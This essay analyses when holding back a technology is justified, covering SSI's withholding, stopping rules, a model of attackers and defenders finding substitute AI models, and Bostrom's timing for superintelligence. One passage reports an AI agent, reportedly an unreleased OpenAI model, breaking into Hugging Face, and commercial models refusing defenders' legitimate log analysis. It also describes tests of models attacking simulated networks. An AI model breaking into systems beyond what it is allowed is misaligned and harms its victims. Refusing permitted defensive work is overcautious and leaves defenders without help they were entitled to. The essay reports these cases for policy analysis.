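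An individual with a phone can start using a new chatbot on the day it is released, so the simple arithmetic is about right for her. It is also about right for criminals because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. A short delay could therefore hold back misuse for its full length, while slow-moving institutions would lose almost nothing. This is an argument for withholding, but Kapoor and Narayanan generally oppose restrictions on release because these can deny the public access in order to stop a few bad actors. They would rather make society harder to attack.

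## When a more important problem is a reason to hold back

Anyone who makes people wait for a useful technology has to show that the wait helps with a more important problem. Waiting may save time and money needed for that problem, or it may prevent harm by letting a protective technology arrive first.

### Time and money

Lack of time can justify setting aside an unfinished technology, as it probably did when Edison left the phonograph to work on the electric light. But once a technology works, the inventor only has to hand it over to others, so keeping it secret saves only the time the handover would take.

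In the example of the inventor who has a working device and wants to cure a different disease, five years of her work bring the cure forward by three months, a ratio of twenty to one. Spending two weeks publishing plans for the device would therefore delay the cure by about 17 hours. The cure would save 10,000 lives a year, so about 19 people would die because of the delay. The device saves about 19 lives a week, so publishing saves more lives than the delay loses if it gets the device to patients more than a week sooner.

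Even a slow handover can pass this test. If it gets the device to patients two years before a rival could, it saves 2,000 lives, and she would have to spend four years on it before the delay to the cure led to as many deaths. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is worse near the end of her research. If the cure is almost finished and nobody else can finish it, a two-week interruption might delay it by the full two weeks and lead to nearly 400 deaths, as many as the device prevents in 20 weeks. In that case she should finish the cure before publishing, but that doesn't justify keeping the plans secret for five years.

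### When handing over is expensive

Some technologies are harder to give away than a set of plans because users want repairs, corrections and answers to their questions. A licensee can usually provide this support, but not if the technology runs only on the holder's equipment. Most big AI companies let customers use their models over the internet, so every customer takes up chips that could be running experiments. Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that much of his competitors' computing power goes to serving users, and that they also need a large staff of engineers and salespeople. If a company released a model with open weights, users would supply the computing power, but the company could never take the model back.

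The holder may also have to pay for harm the technology causes. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter Laboratories had not been negligent in making its polio vaccine, but still made the company compensate two children who had caught polio from the vaccine. A small laboratory might reasonably refuse to sell a medicine on those terms, although it could license the medicine to an insured company.

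Written instructions sometimes leave out things that matter. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, without contact with people who already knew how to build one. James Collip had similar trouble with insulin when his own method stopped working. A holder in this position has to lend out the same people who are working on the priority problem, so this is probably the most serious drawback of release.

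A release can also reveal a secret to competitors, who may take the product apart or simply learn that such a thing can be built. Sutskever told Patel that releasing a new kind of AI would not show other companies how it worked, but "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information". Secrecy may protect the public if competitors would use that information to build something dangerous, but if they would only build a better product, it protects the holder's lead.

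### Getting the order right

Fear of what competitors would build falls under the other reason for holding back, which is to make one technology arrive before another. Nick Bostrom called the general policy differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence which technologies came first. He argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that means speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

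Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and other funders in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They recommend speeding up technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it, or provide the same benefits with less risk. Governments already do this when they subsidise low-emission energy to replace coal.

Suppose a company is developing a cheap machine that prints DNA to order. Researchers would use it to find treatments that save 500 lives a year, but a terrorist could use it to make a virus. Software that recognises dangerous sequences and refuses to print them would prevent this. The machine will be ready in two years and the software in five. In each year that the machine is on sale without the software, there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 deaths on average. So:

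expected deaths from attacks = 1,000 × (year the software arrives − year the machine arrives)

| What the company does | Years without protection | Expected deaths from attacks | Lives lost to delayed treatments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the machine when it is ready | 3 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Holds it back for one year | 2 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Sells it when ready, and helps to finish the software a year sooner | 2 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
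| Holds it back until the software is ready | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Holds it back and helps with the software | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Here holding back is justified, and it works best when the company also helps with the software. But if a rival starts selling an equally good machine in year two, the danger begins then whatever the company does. Holding back gains nothing, while helping with the software still saves 1,000 lives, so speeding up the protection is the more reliable part of the policy. The example also counts against keeping protective technology secret, because a company that had the software and withheld it to save its staff some time would prolong the danger.

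The calculation depends on knowing which technology is dangerous, and people often get this wrong. Norbert Wiener, for example, was sure that guided missiles could not defend anyone. Suppose the company is only 60 percent sure that its machine does more harm than good. If it is wrong, a year's delay leads to another 1,000 deaths, because researchers would have used the machine to stop natural epidemics. The delay then saves 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200 lives on average, fewer than the 500 lost to delayed treatments. The company would have to be more than 75 percent sure for holding back to make sense.

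Most technologies also have both helpful and harmful uses. Fermi's measurement of carbon was useful for power stations as well as bombs, and an AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Changing the date of a general release does not separate the two uses. To separate them, the holder would have to give the technology to some people before others.

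Sometimes the protection cannot come first, because its developers need the dangerous technology to test it. If the software's developers need the machine, each year that the company holds the machine back delays the software by a year too. The unprotected period still lasts three years but starts later, and patients go without the treatments in the meantime. Some critics argue that engineers never finish a safety system before the technology it is meant to make safe. Fermi's team came close in December 1942, when they fitted the first nuclear reactor with neutron-absorbing rods before starting it. But they had tested smaller assemblies first and could calculate how the reactor would behave. Without a theory that good, developers could wait indefinitely for a finished safeguard.

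### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), is the clearest modern attempt to put a more important problem ahead of products. Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross (Hetzner, 2024). Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. SSI calls building it safely "the most important technical problem of our time" and describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with one product. According to OODA Loop, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company "will not do anything else" until it had built that product.

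The company's main reason is focus. It says it has no product cycles to distract it, and that its business model protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever had seen that pressure at OpenAI. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that his team there had fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI after the success of ChatGPT. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI shortly after Sutskever, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" full of difficult trade-offs, and that it would be nice to come out "only when we are ready, and not before".

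SSI has set products aside, but nobody outside the company knows whether it is also withholding a working model. It does keep back ideas. When Patel asked how machines might learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss in detail.

In the same interview, Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He said the plan might change because the work could take a long time. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, in 5 to 20 years. He also saw value in the most powerful AI being out in the world, and had come to put more weight on deploying AI gradually and in advance, because people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Once people saw it, he expected AI companies to become much more cautious, competitors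 to cooperate on safety, and governments and the public to want to act. He added that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually.

If Sutskever is right about this, premise 2 is doubtful, because hiding powerful AI delays preparations that would help make it safe. Some of those preparations cannot wait. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence, which does what people intend, could solve some problems for us. But agreements to share power, for example, are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to improve explosively. SSI's silence may do little harm, since people can already see what other companies' models do. Its silence would matter much more if SSI had built something far more capable than those models, or very different from them.

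The company has not visibly changed its plan since the interview. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of hardware that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. The announcement still described SSI as a straight-shot laboratory with one product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said in August that the company would launch a language model within days, but no launch followed. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) reported that by 14 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, and it put the chance of one before the new year at 5 percent. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a 42 percent chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

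### Whether products would help

Critics of this approach reply that products pay for the priority work. Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, excluding the cost of serving users. SSI had raised $3 billion in total by then. Sutskever answered that his competitors spread their experiments over many projects, and that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a new idea works. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped start the deep-learning boom, on two graphics chips. Sutskever's argument is a good one about discovering ideas, but he accepted that more computing power helps in building the best system. Announcing the Nvidia deal, he said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

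Whether a product helps depends on where its profits go. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on research, all of it on the priority problem. A product would take 40 percent of that effort and earn $1.5 billion a year after its own costs. In billions of dollars:

priority work with a product = 0.6 + 1.5 × share of the profit spent on the priority problem

If the laboratory spends half the profit on the priority problem, the total rises to $1.35 billion. If it spends a fifth, the total falls to $0.9 billion, less than it would have spent without a product. The break-even share is about 27 percent. Competition pushes down the share of profit that goes to the priority problem, and it can remove the profit as well. Sutskever told Patel that AI companies might earn huge revenues but perhaps no profits, because they would have to work hard to stand out from one another. A product that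 makes no profit takes people away from the priority work without providing any money for it.

SSI has raised about $8 billion without a product, so investment can pay for such work instead of sales. But few founders could raise that much on their reputation, and investors also exert pressure. Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

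Products also let outsiders judge whether a company is good at its work. Tesla could not show a result beyond about a mile, and SSI has shown the public none. Nvidia saw some of SSI's research before investing, so its investment is some evidence that the research is good. But Nvidia makes the chips that SSI will use, and Globes thought chip purchases would probably repay the investment, so Nvidia's approval is not very independent.

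SSI could provide better evidence without selling anything, by publishing a paper or letting independent researchers test its methods. Other young research companies do this. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 such companies founded over two years. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, but slightly more than half had published code.

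Premise 4, that no less drastic course would do as well, is therefore the weakest part of SSI's case. Avoiding distraction is a good reason not to run a sales department, but SSI could publish a paper on safety without one. SSI might reply that it develops safety and capabilities together, so publishing its safety research would also reveal its capabilities research. That is plausible for some results, but it would be surprising if it were true of everything the company had learned in 29 months.

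Working on the more important problem could also make it worse. In 2024 TIME noted that SSI was at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders believed they could build superintelligence more safely than their competitors, and that the race had accelerated with each new entrant. A company that publishes nothing gives its competitors less to copy, so SSI may have accelerated the race less than the others did. But its fundraising success could still encourage more people to join the race.

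### Stopping rules

Even a holder with a good reason to hold back a technology may never release it, because nobody can say when the priority problem is solved. As Singh points out, testing an AI system can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant safety problems remain. SSI promises to advance capabilities while "making sure our safety always remains ahead", but it has published no way to measure this. OpenAI has also been vague, describing a condition for delay that outsiders cannot check. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that developers must be prepared to delay building larger models if their "confidence in safety is not sufficient", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

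The priority problem can also grow while people work on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says such limits would be needed even if AI were perfectly aligned, because people might not be able to control something vastly beyond their understanding. That may well be true, but then people who had agreed to wait until somebody solved alignment would still have another problem to wait for.

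A stopping rule is a statement, made when the withholding begins, of what will end it. It should contain:

- **A condition that outsiders can check.** "No remaining dangers" is impossible to demonstrate, but a maximum failure rate is not. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The trials also have to resemble real use.
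- **A date, and what happens then if nobody has met the condition.** Without this, the holder can renew the wait indefinitely. If the reason for waiting is lack of time, the holder should hand the technology over on that date. If the reason is danger, an automatic release could be reckless, and an outside review is a better default.
- **A person or body other than the holder to judge whether the condition is met.** Otherwise a holder who enjoys its lead, or fears embarrassment, can keep finding the evidence insufficient.
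- **A result that would show the priority work is failing.** If that work stalls, holding the technology back no longer helps it. Tesla could have promised Morgan to return to the small telegraph station unless he had sent useful power ten miles by the end of 1902.

OpenAI's proposal, which concerns building more capable models rather than releasing them, includes part of this. It would define capability thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also wants the standards to apply to everyone so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says that pausing work on its own most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The proposal does not yet give a figure for any threshold, set a date or name a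 judge.

SSI could adopt a stopping rule without giving up its plan. For example, it could promise to publish each of its safety methods by the end of 2027 unless an independent reviewer agreed that the method would help someone build a dangerous system. The company could still refuse to sell anything, but it would need a specific reason for each method it kept secret.

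## Whom withholding delays

A stopping rule sets the latest date at which a holder will release a technology, but the harm of withholding it ends sooner if a substitute appears. The benefit of withholding also ends at that point if the holder was trying to prevent misuse, but not if the holder was trying to save time for other work.

Suppose a technology would save 100 lives a month, but criminals would use it to kill 150 people a month. Withholding it for two years saves 24 × 50 = 1,200 lives on balance if no substitute appears, but only 150 if one reaches everybody after three months. If the criminals find a substitute after three months and everyone else needs a year, withholding does net harm, because it prevents 450 deaths but leaves 1,200 people to die whom the technology would have saved. The holder therefore has to ask how soon each group will find a substitute.

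### How often somebody else invents it

Rivals supplied the graphophone and a transatlantic radio telegraph when Edison and Tesla did not, but famous cases make rivals look more dependable than they are. In a more systematic search, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway.

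The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that inventions with a single inventor are the exception. He later wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. Lemley (2011), a law professor at Stanford, used this research to criticise patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He added that between 90 and 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against people who came up with the invention themselves rather than copying it.

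This evidence shows that simultaneous invention is common, but not how common. Ogburn and Thomas set out to collect inventions with several inventors, so their list cannot show how many others had only one. The lawsuits have the same defect, because someone who patents a thing nobody else thinks of has nobody to sue. Lemley himself cites a more sceptical reading of the history, by Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner.

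Inventions made "at about the same time" can be years apart. Kelly gives three examples from chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen, in which the discoveries came within about a month of one another. But according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the discoveries in most of the 148 cases came within the same decade. A historian could reasonably call two vaccines developed nine years apart a multiple invention, but if the first were withheld, people would die of the disease before the second arrived.

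A holder can use conditions in its own field, rather than an average, to judge how soon others will invent the same thing. Lemley gives several reasons why inventors converge: customers suddenly want something, a component such as a battery becomes much cheaper, or the next step follows from work that everyone in the field has read. He also cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that simultaneous invention is rare where people guard knowledge closely. The obstetric forceps fit that description, since few surgeons had anything to build on. Today's AI developers, by contrast, have many well-funded competitors who read the same papers, so they should expect substitutes soon.

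### When the substitute is worse

Two people can invent the same kind of thing, but one version may be better than the other. *Do simultaneous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), a post on the patent blog IPBiz, objects to Lemley on these grounds, arguing that the simultaneous inventors had different inventions, so the public could not have swapped one for another.

The light bulb is a good example. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but a bulb that soon burns out cannot light a city. Lemley credits Edison only with finding a bamboo filament that worked better in a bulb by Sawyer and Man. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), Howells and Katznelson say he has his facts wrong about Edison, Watt's steam engine and the Wright brothers. Lemley answered in *Lemley Responds*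 (2011) that his point was that inventors both build on one another's work and race each other. Even if they do, one of them can end up with much the best version, and people waiting for the technology need a version that works.

Sometimes the later version is better. On Lemley's account, Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better aeroplanes than the Wrights, but the Wrights' patent lawsuits delayed those planes for more than a decade. James Watt's broad patent may have had a better effect, because it drove rivals to look for different steam engine designs, one of which made steam power practical.

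The inventor with the device and the cure shows how much quality matters. Her device would save 1,000 lives a year, she withholds it for five years, and a rival's device appears after two. If the rival's device saves only 60 percent as many people, patients keep losing something for the other three years:

lives lost = 1,000 × (2 + 0.4 × 3) = 3,200

If the rival's device is as good as hers, withholding loses 2,000 lives and her earlier cure saves 2,500, a net gain of 500. With the poorer substitute, withholding loses 3,200 lives, a net loss of 700 after counting the cure. Withholding would break even if the rival's device were about 83 percent as good as hers. If she were withholding a weapon, a poor substitute would favour secrecy, because her enemies would have to rely on it.

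### Attackers, defenders and casual wrongdoers

Commey built a mathematical model of how withholding affects three groups. In it, a developer has finished an AI model that could help people attack computer systems or defend them. The developer can release the weights, or it can restrict access by running the model on its own computers or admitting only approved users. The first group is well-equipped attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can look for a substitute if they cannot get the model. The second is ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, who can also look for a substitute but have less money. The third is casual wrongdoers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but have almost no other source.

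The rate at which a group finds substitutes is λ (lambda), with λ_S for well-equipped attackers and λ_D for ordinary defenders. Commey assumes that it stays constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer than when it began. The average wait is then 1/λ. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A rate of 0.95 does not mean a 95 percent chance of success within a year. If e is the mathematical constant 2.718, the chance of having a substitute after t years is:

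1 − e^(−λt)

After one year that is 61 percent for attackers and 50 percent for defenders.

Each rate is the sum of contributions from separate routes. Suppose attackers' 0.95 consisted of 0.50 from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), 0.25 from theft and 0.20 from foreign releases. Security good enough to stop all theft would lower their rate to 0.70, the same as the defenders', without making any defender wait longer.

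Commey's first result concerns the total time that each group has access under restriction. He gives later access less weight, using a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year, so that access two years from now counts about half as much as access today. For either group, the discounted years of access, A, come to:

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

Under restriction, attackers get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 1/ρ, or 2.86, so attackers lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95. Because A always rises with λ, restriction gives attackers an advantage on average exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With these rates, defenders still find a substitute first 42 percent of the time.

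His second result concerns how much release adds by a particular date. Let q be the capability that the model gives a group that would otherwise have nothing comparable. Release helps only if the group would not have found a substitute by then, so the expected addition, ΔC, is:

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to everyone, q can be one unit for each group. After one year:

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of already having a substitute | Capability that release adds |
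|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual wrongdoers | About 0 | About 0 | Nearly 1 |

If the model is equally useful to both sides, the first two rows suggest that release favours defence, but it may not be. Commey's baseline gives attackers a q of 1.10 and defenders 0.95, which brings the figures closer together, at 0.43 and 0.47. In another of his examples, the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, and release helps attackers more even though they find substitutes four times as fast.

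Casual wrongdoers can turn release from a net benefit into a net loss because restriction stops them. Suppose a unit of capability prevents 10 units of harm when defenders have it and causes 8 when well-equipped attackers have it. Release then prevents about 5.0 units and causes 3.1, a net benefit of 1.9. If casual wrongdoers as a group would do 3 units of harm with the model, release becomes a net loss of 1.1. They can have this effect even if they are much less dangerous than the professionals, because nearly all the harm they do would be new. Another drawback of release is that the developer can never take the weights back.

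### The threshold for release

The faster well-equipped attackers find substitutes, the less restriction achieves. Commey works out how fast they must be before open release becomes the better policy. He uses a simple version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to attackers' capability. Let V be the value of keeping the model's capability from these attackers for ever. Let θ (theta) be restriction's lead over release if they could never find a substitute, as a fraction of V. Release becomes better when λ_S exceeds:

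λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

If V is 10 and restriction leads by 6, θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.525 a year, which means an average wait of 1.9 years. Commey's baseline attackers need less time than that, so the developer should release. If restriction leads by 9, the threshold rises to 3.15 a year, and release is better only if attackers need less than about four months on average.

There may be no threshold. If casual misuse and permanent losses outweigh all the benefits of release, restriction's lead exceeds V, and restriction is better however quickly the professionals find substitutes. Release can also be better at any speed, if its benefits are large enough. Someone who argues that "the Chinese will have it in six months anyway" has therefore addressed only one part of the comparison, even if the estimate is right.

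Commey also compared four policies in a fuller model: restriction, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not bother. He tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, restriction in 18.3 percent, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent.

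These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges that Commey chose for the inputs. When he narrowed the ranges, restriction's share fell to 7.7 percent. When he widened them, it rose to 32.3 percent, almost level with open weights with safeguards at 33.4 percent. It is more informative to see which inputs change the answer:

| Input | Restriction's share in the lowest quarter of the range | In the highest quarter |
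|---|---|---|
| Attackers' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from casual misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Risk of a one-off disaster under restriction, such as a break-in at the developer | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Over these ranges, casual misuse matters about three times as much as attackers' speed. A developer deciding whether to release a model might learn more by estimating how many amateurs it would make dangerous than by concentrating on foreign governments and criminal gangs, as people tend to do in public debate.

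### How far behind the substitutes are

Commey's rates are illustrative, and he says nobody has measured them. The closest evidence is how long open-weight models take to match closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Raschka (2026) compared their scores on an index that combines many tests in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

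The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Both figures are also backward-looking. The best closed model scored 368 on 3 December, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that score.

The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate and warn that some come from only a few tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap was four months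 on short tasks that test particular skills and nearly seven on long simulated attacks (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report of a WIRED story, describes a test in which AI models broke into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73 percent. In the harder of two scenarios, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21. DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 per attempt and OpenAI's cost $17 to $46, so an attacker could afford many attempts with the weaker model.

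Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train their models on public questions, intentionally or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

### A substitute that reaches everyone at once

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but an open-weight release reaches both on the same day, along with casual wrongdoers. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after the developer finishes its own, and everyone still without a substitute downloads it. With Commey's baseline rates, the average wait falls to 4.8 months for well-equipped attackers and 5.1 months for defenders, which shrinks the attackers' lead from four and a half months to about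 nine days. Casual wrongdoers wait the full six months and then get the capability anyway, so releasing the developer's model adds almost nothing to anyone's capability by the end of the year. This calculation is rough, because Commey's rates already include some foreign releases. But where open-weight models are this close behind, who finds a substitute first matters much less than he suggests. The main question is whether six months of protection justifies going without the benefits for that time.

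However, the hardware needed to run a model brings back some of the inequality that a public release removes. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and that the recommended setup needs 64 or more specialised chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader. A government can buy the chips, but a small hospital has to rent access from a company that runs the model or use a weaker one.

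Restrictions can also hamper a defender during an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. According to Commey, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models refused because the data contained real attack commands. To finish the analysis, the team needed an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. OpenAI later found that one of its unreleased research models had been mainly responsible for the break-in, so withholding that model from the public had not prevented it from doing harm.

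The measured gaps are probably too short for a model that the public has never used. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the gap is three months by his method but six from when the company could have released it. Withholding can also slow the substitute, because competitors cannot distil a model whose outputs they never see. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that obstacles to distillation and American chip controls could together widen the Chinese developers' gap to about nine months. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself may therefore delay everyone, including the people the model would have helped, by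 considerably more than three months.

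## How long to wait

A holder that has no close rivals and can make its technology safer by waiting still has to decide when to stop waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers this decision in an extreme case, an AI that might kill everybody but might also cure ageing. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and finds that a short wait is often worthwhile and a long one seldom is. In *Astronomical Waste*, where he also counted future people, he could justify waiting for millions of years.

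### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of superintelligence have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation she may live for several more months, but her risk of a fatal heart attack keeps rising. The operation could kill her today or give her many healthy years. She could also wait for a better surgeon, but she might die first. Bostrom thinks everyone is in roughly her position, since about 170,000 people die every day and most of the rest have only a few decades left.

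His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years to live. With it, new medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that rate life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

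(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The calculation does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, as Bostrom told a reader who took it that way in the online discussion of his paper. At a 90 percent risk, remaining life expectancy would be 140 years, more than three times what it is now. But that average combines a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years with a 90 percent chance that everyone dies the same day, a gamble most people would surely refuse. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower.

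### A waiting rule

Suppose that a fraction m of people die each year from ordinary causes, and that a launch today would kill everyone with probability p. Safety research reduces p at a yearly rate k, so a short wait lowers the risk at a rate of k × p a year. Meanwhile people die at the rate m, but they miss the benefits only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is m × (1 − p) a year. The best moment to launch comes when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

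k × p = m × (1 − p), which gives p = m / (m + k)

A life expectancy of 40 years makes m 0.025. Let k be 0.25, which means that research removes about 22 percent of the remaining risk each year. The launch should then wait until the risk has fallen to 0.025 / 0.275, or about 9 percent. If it starts at 20 percent:

wait = ln(0.20 / 0.091) / 0.25 ≈ 3.2 years

This rule is a simplification because it assumes that nobody dies after a successful launch. Bostrom's full formula allows for those deaths, and with the same inputs it gives a launch risk of 8.8 percent and a wait of 3.3 years. Once waiting is an option, replacing the 1,400 years with a million would barely change the launch date. But if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best wait would be about seven and a half years.

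His table of waiting times has no row for a 22 percent rate of progress, but the example fits between two of its rows. For a starting risk of 20 percent:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 22% (the example above) | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Long waits aren't justified when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes so low that further waiting gains little, or when it is very slow, because people die while the risk hardly changes. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits, but if the risk starts at 20 percent, no steady rate justifies waiting more than about 3.3 years. Higher starting risks justify longer waits. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

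Oddly, the rule implies that a developer whose safety research is going badly should launch sooner. That is right only if nothing could speed up the research. Suppose research removes 5 percent of the risk each year, so the rule recommends launching immediately when the risk of extinction is 20 percent. If the developer could raise the rate to 22 percent by moving staff and computers to safety work, it should do so and wait about three years. Living people's chance of benefiting would rise from 80 to 84 percent, even after allowing for those who die during the wait, and the risk of extinction would fall by more than half.

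### Discounting and risk aversion

Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the best wait. A failed launch would deprive people of the next few decades, which they value almost fully, while much of the benefit of success would come centuries later. But if life after a launch would also be much better than life now, an impatient person wants it to start soon, so discounting can shorten the wait.

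Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom models this by making a life's value proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling a life's length adds only 67 percent to its value. Studies in health economics usually put the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85. The next table adds his assumptions one at a time.

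| Assumptions | Best wait if a 20% risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 3.9 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch, as well | None | 3.2 years |
| Risk aversion, as well | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |

Research in the right-hand column is so productive that people with quite different values would choose nearly the same date, but in the left-hand column, where research is slow, whether they would wait at all depends on their values. With all three adjustments, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 percent to about 61 percent. That is still far more risk than most people would accept, so the model's risk aversion seems mild for this kind of decision.

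### Hurrying, then pausing

Safety research probably does not advance at a steady rate. Until somebody builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, before and after such a system exists, and expects the fastest progress at the start of the second phase.

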